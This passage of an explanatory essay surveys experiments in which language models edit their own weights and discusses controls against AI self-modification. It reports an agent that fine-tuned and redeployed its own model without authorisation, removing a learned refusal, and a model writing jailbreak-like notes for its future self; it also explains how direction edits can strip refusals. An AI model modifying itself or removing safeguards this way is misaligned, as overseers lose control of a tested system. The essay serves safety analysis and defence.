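Goedecke objects in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing. Goedecke would have started by writing looping and non-looping texts, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and trimmed them until the loops stopped. Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a standard calculation. Once the loop direction is known, choosing which weights to change and by how much is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve. Astra took about 8 hours and 28 runs of the model to do this, while Barry's software needed a couple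 of solves of about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights.

The measured improvement holds up despite these criticisms. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra's edit again and got 49.5% on MATH-500. The critics have refuted only the idea that Astra has some new insight into raw numbers. Astra applied published techniques competently, which Honnibal thinks models from a year or two earlier could not have done.

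The critics' version is no more reassuring about self-modification risk than the original, because it means that the know-how for editing a language model's weights is in the research literature, where a model can learn it in training or look it up later. Barry's calculation shows that an expert can also pack much of this know-how into a tool, so that its user needs to understand less. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that an open-weight model running on a laptop could also interpret the raw weights of a small game-playing network, so this ability is not limited to frontier models.

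### A model edits its own weights

Astra was working on a different, much weaker model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, access to its own 27 billion weights.

Each session began with a message telling the model that it would be editing its own weights. The model was given its graded answers to 256 practice math problems. It also had a Python session in which it could read and replace almost any table of weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, either to record its hidden states or to answer practice problems with and without its current edit. The software blocked any code that trained the model or used the internet. The edit affected only these test runs, so the copy doing the reasoning did not change.

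In one early session, Fan and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens to make testing faster. The model found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop when it should. It then compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, much as Astra had compared normal and looping texts, and tried removing the difference in the late layers, where it was largest. In tests, this mostly made results worse.

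After several failures, the model guessed that the problem might start earlier in the network. It averaged its hidden states over 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers at layer 8 of 64, and removed 5% of the resulting direction from that layer's output. Results were better with the change in three tests in a row, so the model submitted the edit. On 490 problems it had never seen, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a statistically significant but very small gain.

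Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with a better procedure. The model could compare up to four edits at once, and the software checked its final choice on 256 reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In five sessions the model submitted nothing. The edits submitted in the other three changed accuracy on the 490 unseen problems by 0.5 points (which could be chance), 4.0 points and 6.6 points.

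The 4.0-point edit again used a direction that separates finished from unfinished answers. For the 6.6-point edit, the model raised one setting by the same amount in the 48 of its 64 layers that use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text so far and lets older material fade. According to the model's explanation, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

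Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, which makes the process sound more cumulative than it was. Three independent results will come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, made the edits cumulative. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote eight candidate edits in each of five generations. A program tested the candidates on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one if it helped, and the edited model then wrote the next batch. The four accepted edits raised accuracy on those problems from 73.95% to 76.45%. On another 500 problems that were not used for selection, accuracy rose only from 76.30% to 77.75%. That gain of 1.45 points could be chance, since Fan and colleagues' margins of error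 were about 1.5 points either way on a test of nearly the same size with twice as many answers per problem. The model can clearly edit itself repeatedly in this way, but there is little sign yet that doing so makes it a better editor.

None of this needed a training pipeline. Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions each took a few hours on a single graphics chip and only required running the model, which takes far less memory than full fine-tuning. Blocking training jobs therefore doesn't prevent these edits if the weight files are still writable.

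### Repairing a damaged copy

Editing a healthy model can fail because there is nothing simple to fix. To rule this out, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one table of weights in layer 30 with random numbers about 200 times larger than normal. The copy got every practice problem wrong. They told the undamaged model only that a fault had corrupted some values in a copy of itself, and asked it to find and repair the damage.

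The model first flagged the early layers, but its tests ruled out edits to them. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical one in each layer's output tables. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and at most 162 in every other table. The model capped every weight in that table, and in 19 others it had wrongly flagged, at 15 times the typical size.

On unseen mathematics problems, the repair raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged table would have raised it to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. Although the model had tested the repair only on text, accuracy on six benchmarks that use images also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

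The debugging is impressive, but a healthy model did it, so the result doesn't show that a broken system can repair itself. The fault was also easy to see once the model looked in the right way, because only a large fault would have noticeably hurt the copy's performance. When Fan and colleagues tried noise 20 or 60 times the normal size, the copy performed about as well as before.

### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

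Both Astra and the 27B model succeeded by getting a model to finish its answers. How much of the gain this explains can be worked out from Fan and colleagues' figures, since an unfinished answer always counts as wrong:

| Version of the 27B model | Answers that finish | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of those that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| With the 4.0-point edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
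| With the 6.6-point edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The edited models finished more answers, but the share of finished answers that were correct (last column) did not change, so nothing here suggests that they had become better at mathematics. The edit removed part of a fault that had been hiding an ability they already had.

Astra's failure with Gemma 3 270M fits this explanation. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the same task and the same 50 runs, but it could not meaningfully improve the model's mathematics. Gemma rarely loops, so Astra had no such obstacle to remove. By Barry's account, Takehi and colleagues also concluded that an edit could uncover an ability the model already had but could not add a new one.

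This is probably because removing a direction turns down something the network already computes, so one direction and one strength are enough to describe the change. A model that has never learned to solve equations has no such direction. To add that skill by editing weights, someone would have to build the steps of the method out of weights spread over many layers without disturbing their other functions. Training can do this, but nobody knows how to write the resulting weights directly for a large model.

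Writing weights directly is possible for small networks. Given only the rules of some simple arcade games, Astra wrote networks of about 20,000 weights that beat networks trained by conventional reinforcement learning for 100 million steps. With 500 million steps, the trained networks won at two of the three games Honnibal lists. Goedecke points out that people have also written small networks by hand when they could state the task as a simple program. How far this skill extends to larger networks will probably depend on how good models become, so the limit Takehi and colleagues found with Gemma may not be permanent.

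A limit of this kind would reassure people who worry about a system making itself much more intelligent. It would do less to reassure people who worry about safeguards, because a safeguard can also be an obstacle that an edit removes. Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and others, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and if refusal depends on one direction, the kind of edit that stops a model from looping could also stop it from refusing. Goedecke compares Astra's method to Heretic, a tool that people already use to stop models from refusing. The models in these experiments were working on mathematics and none tried to remove a safeguard, but their tests would not have detected the loss of one.

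### The same access at four sizes

Fan and colleagues repeated their experiment with three smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. All four models had the same tools, task and limits on running the model and code. The table shows the sessions that allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and the attempts to repair a damaged copy, which they ran the same way for every model size.

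| Model | Code that failed to run | Tests of its edits | Result on its own weights | Accuracy of the damaged copy after the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | No edit | 0% (no edit) |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | Withdrew its edits, which had reduced its accuracy to 0% | 0% |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27B | 25% | 5 | Withdrew its edit | 33.0% |

(The first two columns of figures are for the sessions on the models' own weights.)

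The 2B model made little progress. Almost all of its code failed, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model could write working code, and it tested its edits repeatedly. In every test, the original version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding changes, to as many as 240 tables of weights, and undid them only at the end of the session.

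The 9B model made a subtler mistake. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or done nothing, but submitted them anyway. Afterwards it produced garbled text until it ran out of tokens. In its repair session, its code printed how widely the weights varied in each table. The figure for the damaged table was about eight times as high as any other, but the model did not comment on it.

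Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself "emerges with scale". The repair sessions support this fairly well, since all four models worked under the same conditions and only the largest succeeded. The evidence from models editing their own weights is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At the answer length that all four shared, none of them improved anything, including the 27B model. The 27B model's gains came from sessions with shorter answers, which allowed more tests, and its best result came from a series of eight sessions. The smaller models had one complete session each and were not tested under these easier conditions. A 9B model with eight attempts and an outside check might have produced something useful.

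Faster feedback let the 27B model do better work with the same write access. With long answers, each test took about half an hour. The model ran five tests, estimated its direction from a single pair of answers, and withdrew. With short answers, it ran 15 tests and used 40 answers for its final direction.

### Trial and error in place of skill

Ling and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a simple link between size and success. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired, edit itself. It is less than half the size of the 2B model that could not produce an edit, but it had much more help. A fixed program forced its proposals into a valid format, applied each one to a copy of the model, and kept the edit only if the copy solved more practice problems.

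The best self-edited versions of the original model scored 61.0% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, up from 11.8%, and 24.7% on MATH-500, up from 7.0%. Further rounds raised the best MATH-500 score to 32.2%. These scores are the best of many runs. In runs that Ling and colleagues had picked in advance, the average gain was 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

The small model seems to have had almost no understanding of what it was doing. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated earlier ones or broke a rule in the instructions. The first layer received 62% of its valid edits when the list of editable tables was in order, but only 3% when the list was shuffled. Its edits often reused a number it had just read, and it explained one successful edit with a sentence about the price of a chair, taken from a practice answer.

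Some of the best edits changed how quickly the first layer forgets earlier input. The 27B model found its 6.6-point edit, which also affected forgetting, by studying its failures and testing. The small model apparently chose the first-layer setting because it was near the top of the list.

Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a random number generator. On GSM8K, random search did as well as the model under the same conditions, with best scores of 32.8% and 31.9%. On MATH-500, random search found nothing with the same number of attempts, while the model reached 17.3%. So the model's proposals were somewhat better than chance, but the results depended heavily on the program that tested and selected them.

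This worked partly because the fault is easy to fix. The model fails to finish about 90% of its answers, and almost anything that breaks the repetition helps. Even so, most random edits did not help. Out of 352 single random edits tested on similar word problems, 24 scored above the range that Ling and colleagues attributed to noise, and 78 scored below it. Noise alone would put about 18 on each side. A system that changes its weights at random is therefore much more likely to harm itself than to improve, unless something outside it discards the failed edits.

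The 4B and 9B models had no such protection, because Fan and colleagues let them decide which changes to keep, and the models chose badly. Self-editing takes skill at proposing changes and at judging them. A test program can replace the skill at judging. If the fault is simple enough and there is compute for many attempts, the program can also make up for most of a lack of skill at proposing changes.

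### Machine learning knowledge and general skill

Like GPT-5.6 Luna in Xu's scaffold experiment, the 9B model had enough access to change itself but not enough skill to improve itself. An incompetent edit is still a failure for a developer who wants the system to stay as tested, although an edit that reduces accuracy to zero is easy to notice.

It is harder to say how much of this know-how is machine learning knowledge, because larger models differ from smaller ones in nearly every ability, including programming, persistence after failed attempts and reasoning from evidence. The 2B model most obviously struggled to write code that runs. The 4B model ignored its test results, and the 9B model designed tests that could not show harm. These are failures of programming and scientific method that more knowledge of neural networks would not have fixed.

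Fan and colleagues also supplied much of the specialist knowledge. In their opening message, they told each model to study its failures first, find the part of the network responsible, and compare versions on the same problems. Their tools included functions to calculate the difference between two groups' average hidden states and to remove a direction from a table of weights, which are the two main steps of the method. Zhang and Li suggested the same method in their prompt. In the scaffold experiments, a written guide was enough to stop weak models from drifting, but here the smaller models failed even with both a guide and the tools.

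None of these models had machine learning knowledge withheld, so the experiments can't show what would happen if a model were as capable as the 27B one in other ways but its developers had removed the subject from its training data. If the chemistry system described earlier could write to its own weights, it might well manage the repair, because looking for a value wildly out of line with the rest is a routine check on laboratory data. It is less clear that it could manage steering, since it would have to know that hidden states exist and that the difference between two averages is meaningful. But it could learn both from a page of documentation, and chemists routinely compare the averages of two groups.

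A direct test would take two models of the same size and general ability, one trained without documents on machine learning, and give both the same access to their weights. Each would need several sessions, some with Fan and colleagues' helper functions and some without. If the model without the knowledge failed only when the functions were missing, withholding the knowledge would be a safeguard only until someone gave the model those tools.

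## Restricting access to weights, code, compute and training

The main argument for restricting access is that an AI system that cannot write to its weights cannot edit them, whether it is as skilled as the 27B model or far more skilled. A developer who relies on the system's lack of knowledge has to keep estimating what it knows and what it could work out. File permissions, once set correctly, hold for weak and strong systems alike, at least until a system is strong enough to find flaws in the software that enforces them.

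### A capable system that does not change itself

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a version of this idea that predates today's language models. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.) The entry describes a scenario in which the first very powerful AI system consists of algorithms people understand and gets its power from a huge computing cluster instead of from rewriting itself. People constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. Cracking protein folding is one of the entry's examples of what such a system might do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely did that in 2020 without modifying itself, so a system can be extremely useful to a science without being able to change itself.

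According to the entry, a ban on self-modification would make several hard problems much simpler. Developers would not have to show that a system's goals and safeguards survive when it rewrites itself. They could more easily limit dangerous capabilities. They could also identify which of the system's internal concepts match the things they care about, without a rewrite later replacing those concepts.

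Present-day developers get a more ordinary benefit, which is that test results from January still describe the chemistry system in June. However, a frozen language model offers only part of what the entry describes. Its developers understand the algorithm that trained it but can't interpret the resulting weights, so they know the system hasn't changed but don't fully understand it.

Restricting a system in this way means giving up whatever it could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knew how large that gain would be when the Arbital entry appeared, and a cautious developer might lose to a less cautious one. Arbital gives this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, did not limit its work to such designs. A chemistry laboratory gives up less, because it needs a good research tool and isn't racing to build the world's most powerful system.

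In the discussion below the entry, a critic denies that self-modification is a special problem. The critic argues that people already use software to build AI, and that AI systems will gradually take over more of that work. If developers can control one year's AI systems, using them to help design the next year's shouldn't make control much harder. And if a system is already building successors against its developers' wishes, they have lost control anyway. The reply is that AI systems may become good at designing AI long before they can help control it. EURISKO, for example, improved itself to some extent, but Douglas Lenat had to handle every problem of control himself. Existing ways of monitoring a system might then fail on the algorithms it designs.

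The critic has a point about systems that already act against their developers. But a ban on self-modification also prevents a system that is working as intended from damaging itself or removing a safeguard.

Deciding to build a system that doesn't modify itself isn't enough to get one. Arbital's entry compares such a system to people, who can't rewire their own brains but invented calculators to do arithmetic differently. A capable AI system might likewise build tools or other agents that change how it works. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński therefore add a ban on creating agents in the system's surroundings. They expect it to be hard to stop a powerful system from optimising itself.

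An AI system doesn't need a special feature to be able to change itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent with versatile ways of acting on an environment that includes itself can in principle modify itself, for instance by changing its source code. A software agent's code, notes and weights are files, often stored on the same kind of machine that it uses for its work. A developer who wants to keep these files out of the agent's reach has to separate them deliberately.

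### Acting on what surrounds the system

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, give a practical reason to start with access. They study loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, what smaller abilities each consists of, or how much of each is dangerous, so it is hard to test for them.

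Anthropic and Google DeepMind used different thresholds for AI research in 2025, so the same system could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A system crossed Google DeepMind's if people had used it to speed up AI development substantially compared with historical rates. Separate thresholds for each ability can also miss a danger that comes from several abilities combined.

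A developer can know which tools and accounts a system has without settling any of this, so Stix and colleagues propose acting on the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions.

Deployment context means a system's use and its environment. A system that transcribes archives for an army carries less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development as high-stakes, along with military uses and critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. The chemistry laboratory isn't on that list, but if its staff asked the system to fix its own software or prepare data for its next version, they would be using it for AI development and, by this standard, should review the system's access again.

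For each affordance, a developer should ask whether the task requires it and what else it makes possible. The ability to create cloud accounts, for example, could let a system give itself more computing resources. If the task requires an affordance, the developer can still use permissions to limit it, such as by letting a system read posts on a social media site but not publish any.

Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that gives each user or program only the access it needs for its task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts it first among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

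The chemistry system has to read papers and earlier results, submit simulations and save their output. It can do all of this without opening its own weights or altering the software that runs it. Removing access that the system never uses has almost no downside for the researchers, so it is worth doing even if they think self-modification is unlikely.

### An agent that retrained its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, shows what can happen when an agent has more access than its task requires. Irregular used one open-weight model in two roles. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain-language requests, such as adding a column to a table, into commands in a fictional query language called kelp. The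 model had no way to know kelp, and the application scored 0% on the test queries at the start.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, testing tools, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. The agent ran on the same model as the application, so it had also replaced the model that would power future copies of itself.

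Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or files suggested training, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Retraining could change more than the model's knowledge of kelp. Irregular showed that a retrained model can memorise sensitive data and repeat it later, even when it can no longer access the source. An update by the agent also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent running on the shared model.

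The experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real company, because Irregular put everything the agent needed within its reach and chose a fault that training is good at fixing. A description of kelp in the application's instructions might also have helped. But the experiment is a good answer to the critic of Arbital's entry. The agent was carrying out an ordinary maintenance task, and nobody had told it to leave the model alone. Developers can lose a safeguard this way even if the system never turns against them.

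The experiment also gives another reason to restrict access. Agents with training tools at hand were more likely to propose training, so their affordances influenced their tendencies, whereas the causal chain described earlier treats the two as separate and puts tendencies first. Removing the tools therefore makes the change impossible and probably also makes the agent less likely to plan for it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see, of any kind, as authority the agent already holds. It proposes revealing a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and someone has authorised its use.

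Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be a legitimate engineering step, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. Developers should therefore control both whether a task may involve changing the model and how they evaluate and approve the resulting model.

### Interrupting the update

To replace the model, the agent had to access the weights, train them further and deploy the new version. Ordinary security measures can interrupt each step.

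The simplest restriction is to make the weights read-only for every account that the system's code can use. A model only reads its weights when it answers a request, so this doesn't interfere with normal operation. It prevents the system from overwriting its model with a retrained one, and from editing individual weights in place, as Fan and colleagues allowed their 27B model to do. The chemistry laboratory can go further by running its simulation jobs on machines that have no access to the weight files, because those jobs, unlike the software that serves the model, don't need to read the weights. This is safer than read-only access, because a program that can read the weights can also copy them, and it may be able to alter the copy.

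An integrity check detects a change that got past the permissions, whether the system or a careless administrator made it. Before the server loads a model, it checks that

$$H(\text{files about to run}) = H(\text{files approved})$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest. With a common choice of function, the digest is 256 bits long, and changing one weight out of 27 billion gives a completely different digest. Calculating it for a 54 GB model takes a minute or so.

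The list of approved digests has to be stored somewhere the system can't write to. Otherwise the system could change the list, just as the agent in Robeyns and colleagues' experiment could edit the code that included its overseer. The check should also cover the software that runs the model, because steering can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. A matching digest only confirms that someone approved this version, so an approved version with a fault will still pass the check.

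Developers should also give the right to train a model and the right to deploy it to different parties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the long-standing rule that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The rule matters more for agents than for chatbots, because people can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, while an agent acts before people can correct its mistake.

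*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running self-improving agents, contains a detailed design in which no party both writes a program and runs it. In one arrangement, an agent working without network access builds a program. A second agent receives the finished program and can run it but not change it. The approval names the program's digest, so it doesn't cover any other version. *L3M* leaves this arrangement optional, but it always applies a related rule that an agent can pass permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself.

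With such a split, the agent in the kelp experiment could still have trained a new model, but the model would have stayed in a folder until someone approved it. The chemistry laboratory could let its system prepare a candidate model from the latest experimental results and have a staff member install it.

The split is weaker if the approver is another agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites an industry analysis that found the rule breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another. Agents that run on the same model will also tend to overlook the same faults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

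Whoever approves a new model needs to know more than its score on chemistry tasks. Given the kelp experiment, the approver should at least test whether the model still refuses the requests the old one refused, and whether it repeats confidential material from its training data. These tests should be run several times, because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run. Few chemistry groups could repeat a developer's full safety evaluation, so the developer may have to approve large updates.

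*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for agents that improve themselves in stages, permits weight changes only after the other controls are reliable. Broader changes require stricter human review and more rigorous independent attempts to break the system. The design is meant only to reduce risk, because no set of tests can prove that an unrestricted self-modifying system is safe. Such a system may behave differently under conditions the tests didn't cover.

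Compute quotas, which limit how much computing the system's jobs may use, are much less effective. Suppose the laboratory allows the system 500 chip-hours a day for simulations, where a chip-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour.

| Job | Chip-hours | Share of the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a leading model (20,000 chips for 60 days) | 28.8 million | 158 years' worth |
| Fine-tuning a small model, as in PostTrainBench | 10 | 2% of one day's |
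| One session of direct weight editing by the 27B model | A few | About 1% of one day's |
| Editing a scaffold and trying it once | Usually less than 1 | Almost nothing |

The quota rules out pre-training but nothing else in the table. To prevent fine-tuning with a quota alone, the laboratory would have to allow less than ten chip-hours, and the system could hardly run any simulations. A separate quota for each kind of job would work better, with a quota of zero for training language models. Separate quotas depend on recognising what a job is for, so in practice they are permissions to run certain jobs rather than a limit on compute.

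### The writable scaffold

A laboratory that adopted all of these measures would still leave part of the scaffold writable. The chemistry system is more useful if it can keep notes on which simulations failed and write its own analysis scripts, but both change how it works later. Robeyns and colleagues' experiment showed how much code edits alone can achieve. According to Ren and colleagues, self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. As they do, many more organisations will have to decide how much of a scaffold to leave writable.

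The notes a model writes for itself also need protection. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, in one training run, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which a model had written something like a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its rules) for its own later use.

A developer can leave the scaffold's notes and analysis scripts writable while locking the code that launches jobs, enforces permissions and keeps records. Xu's scaffold experiment used a similar division, and the models still had enough freedom to make large changes, some helpful and some harmful. The division can therefore protect particular safeguards, but it can't keep the system behaving as it did when the developers tested it. To do that, they would also have to freeze the notes or clear them regularly, which would make the notes much less useful to the researchers.

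### Training another model instead

Blocking a system's access to its own weights does not stop it from obtaining the weights of other models. Thousands of open-weight models can be downloaded, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that the best are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A system with training tools, compute and internet access could fine-tune one of these models, as the agents in PostTrainBench were assigned to do and did.

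Training a separate model is not strictly self-modification, but it becomes so if the scaffold starts sending work to the new model. The laboratory would then be relying on a model that nobody had tested, just as if the system had retrained itself. Training a separate model is also a modern case of what Yudkowsky and Bagiński wanted to rule out when they added a ban on creating other agents.

An open-weight model may be a more convenient target for an AI system to modify than the system's own weights. The system can edit the open model's weights from the start, without knowing anything about its own design, and the developers' safeguards are relatively easy to remove. The open model might be less capable than a general-purpose frontier system, but it could be more capable than a chemistry system built on a modest model.

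Some of the measures already described also help here. If the machines that run the system's code have no internet access, the code can't download a model. If the scaffold can only call models on an approved list, it can't use a newly trained one until someone adds it. The approved list is probably more important, because it also covers models that reached the laboratory's machines for some other reason.

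A ban on all training would be simpler, but it would hinder research in materials chemistry. Chemists routinely train small neural networks to approximate the forces between atoms, because calculating them from quantum mechanics is very slow. The simulation machines therefore need much the same training software that someone would use to fine-tune a language model. The laboratory could allow networks that predict physical quantities and forbid any that produce text or code. A size limit is a crude but easy way to enforce most of this rule, since networks for atomic forces typically have millions of weights and capable language models have billions.

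### Systems that keep learning

Keeping weights read-only works only if a finished product doesn't need to change them, and developers are working on products that do. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was studying whether models could keep learning in everyday use. The article calls this recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of the term.

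Researchers would have good reasons to want an AI system that learns from its daily work. A chemistry system that learned from every failed synthesis could stop proposing compounds that the laboratory can't make, without having to look up the failures in its notes each time. But it would need a route from its daily work to its weights. Even if a separate program did the training, the system would influence its own training data through the compounds it proposed.

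A developer can keep much of the protection by training the model in batches. The laboratory collects results for a month, a separate account trains a candidate model on them, and a person approves its digest before anyone installs it. The original weights stay read-only, and a removable low-rank addition holds whatever the model has learned since. A month's delay would seriously handicap a personal assistant, but it probably matters much less in a laboratory where a single synthesis can take days.

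A small update can still remove a refusal, and twelve monthly updates that each pass their tests may add up to a model quite different from the original. The laboratory should therefore compare each candidate with the first approved version as well as the latest one. It should also check where the training data came from. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* calls for data grounded in evidence from people or the environment, so that a system doesn't train on its own mistakes. Measurements from a chemistry laboratory meet that standard better than most data, provided the system can't edit them.

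If a product updates its weights continuously, no person can approve each version. Developers would have to rely on automatic tests and limits on what the learning process can use, which give much weaker assurance than keeping the weights fixed.

Commercial pressure favours products with more access. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that every restriction on a system's affordances and permissions also limits what it can do, and that the incentive to loosen restrictions will grow as systems become more capable. They also expect that much more advanced systems may get around them or persuade people to lift them. Outsiders may not notice when a developer loosens its restrictions. According to Axios, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that policymakers lack reliable information about how far companies have automated AI research, and depend too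 heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

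## Restricting machine learning knowledge

File permissions apply to one installation of an AI system. If a technician moves the chemistry system to a new server and forgets to make its weights read-only, that protection is lost. Limits on the system's knowledge move with it, because the knowledge is stored in the weights. A model that never learned how training works will still lack that knowledge on a badly configured server or in another laboratory that runs it with different software.

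This is the best argument for restricting knowledge, because it covers mistakes that nobody foresaw. Ignorance might also keep a system from thinking of retraining. If Irregular's agent had not known about fine-tuning, it would probably have kept working on the application's code and instructions instead of retraining the model.

Restricting machine learning knowledge mainly protects weights and training, since editing a scaffold takes ordinary programming, which the chemistry system needs for its job. Even for weights, the restriction works only if developers can remove the knowledge, keep it out, and still have a useful system.

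### Teaching a system only what it needs

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, addresses developers who have an AI system that can build better AI systems, but who can't see how it works or reliably control it. The plan is to separate the ability to learn from the knowledge learned. First, the developers have the system make a smaller version of itself:

$$\text{Improve}(\text{initial AI},\ \text{initial AI},\ \text{metric}(\text{tasks},\ \text{min-MDL})) \rightarrow \text{distilled AI}$$

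The first entry is the system that does the work, the second is the system it rewrites, and the third is the measure of success. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the most compact specification of a system. The distilled version should be as small as possible, but it must still do well on a broad range of tasks after someone teaches it the relevant subjects. It would therefore lose its vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again. Someone would have to teach it Chinese words, for example, because it couldn't work them out by reasoning.

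The developers then copy this nearly empty learner and teach each copy a single specialty, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft, using only material they have checked. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. The developers can distil each specialist a second time to remove its ability to learn. They start every task from the same saved copy, or checkpoint, so that nothing a specialist learns in one task carries over to the next.

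For larger jobs, the developers combine specialist AI systems. In Drexler's engineering example, one communicates with the users, others propose and test designs, and another keeps a catalogue of designs that worked. The catalogue lets the combined system retain engineering results and little else.

Under the plan, chemistry is easier to withhold than machine learning. Chemistry depends on physical facts, such as the mass of the electron, that a learner can't deduce. But any general learner has to keep some knowledge, perhaps only implicitly, and Drexler expects it to fall within the formal sciences: mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science. Machine learning draws on most of these. The distilled system must also remain capable of recursive improvement, because the first step preserves that ability. Drexler's protection against self-modification therefore comes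 mostly from the second distillation and the restarts.

Much of practical machine learning is arbitrary, though. The name of a function in a training library and the layout of a weight file are conventions that a system could not deduce. A developer has a better chance of withholding these details than the underlying mathematics.

### What other proposals leave out

Under Evan Hubinger's 2020 STEM AI proposal, developers would keep a model from learning about people by training it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. A model without a detailed picture of human psychology should be much worse at deceiving its users, though the choice and format of the problems would still reveal something about the people who wrote them. Machine learning is a branch of science and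 engineering, so a STEM AI could know a lot about it unless its developers also excluded that subject.

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed withholding self-knowledge from an AI. The oracle would learn to predict the world from data such as the contents of the internet, but its model of the world would not identify anything as itself. Users would ask it, for example, for the least improbable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years, and then try the treatment it described. The oracle might read news stories about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, and even its own source code, without concluding that it was that project.

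Byrnes's oracle could still know all of machine learning. Byrnes expected it to help improve itself if users described it in the third person and asked how scientists might make such a system better. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build one, because knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. Byrnes presented the idea as preliminary brainstorming and agreed that its definitions needed work.

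Self-knowledge is also easy to supply. Fan and colleagues told their 27B model in the first message that the weights it could edit were its own.

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argues that to deceive its developers during training, a system would have to know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, and what its overseers are looking for. Developers could remove much of this information from the training data by leaving out the machine learning section of arXiv, a large repository of research papers, and two websites where people discuss AI alignment. The essay's guess is that this would eliminate about 80% of the relevant text. If developers later wanted the model's help with AI research, they could first test the version trained without this text and then fine-tune it on the missing papers.

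The essay also addresses the objection that a very capable system might infer what the filter removed. Its answer is that nobody knows whether this would happen, and that filtering takes little enough effort to be worth trying. That was reasonable in 2023, but there is now better evidence on how well such filters work.

### Filtering the training data

Nobody has distilled a language model in Drexler's sense. Developers instead control what a model knows by data filtering, which removes documents on a subject before training, or by unlearning, which alters a trained model to suppress what it has learned.

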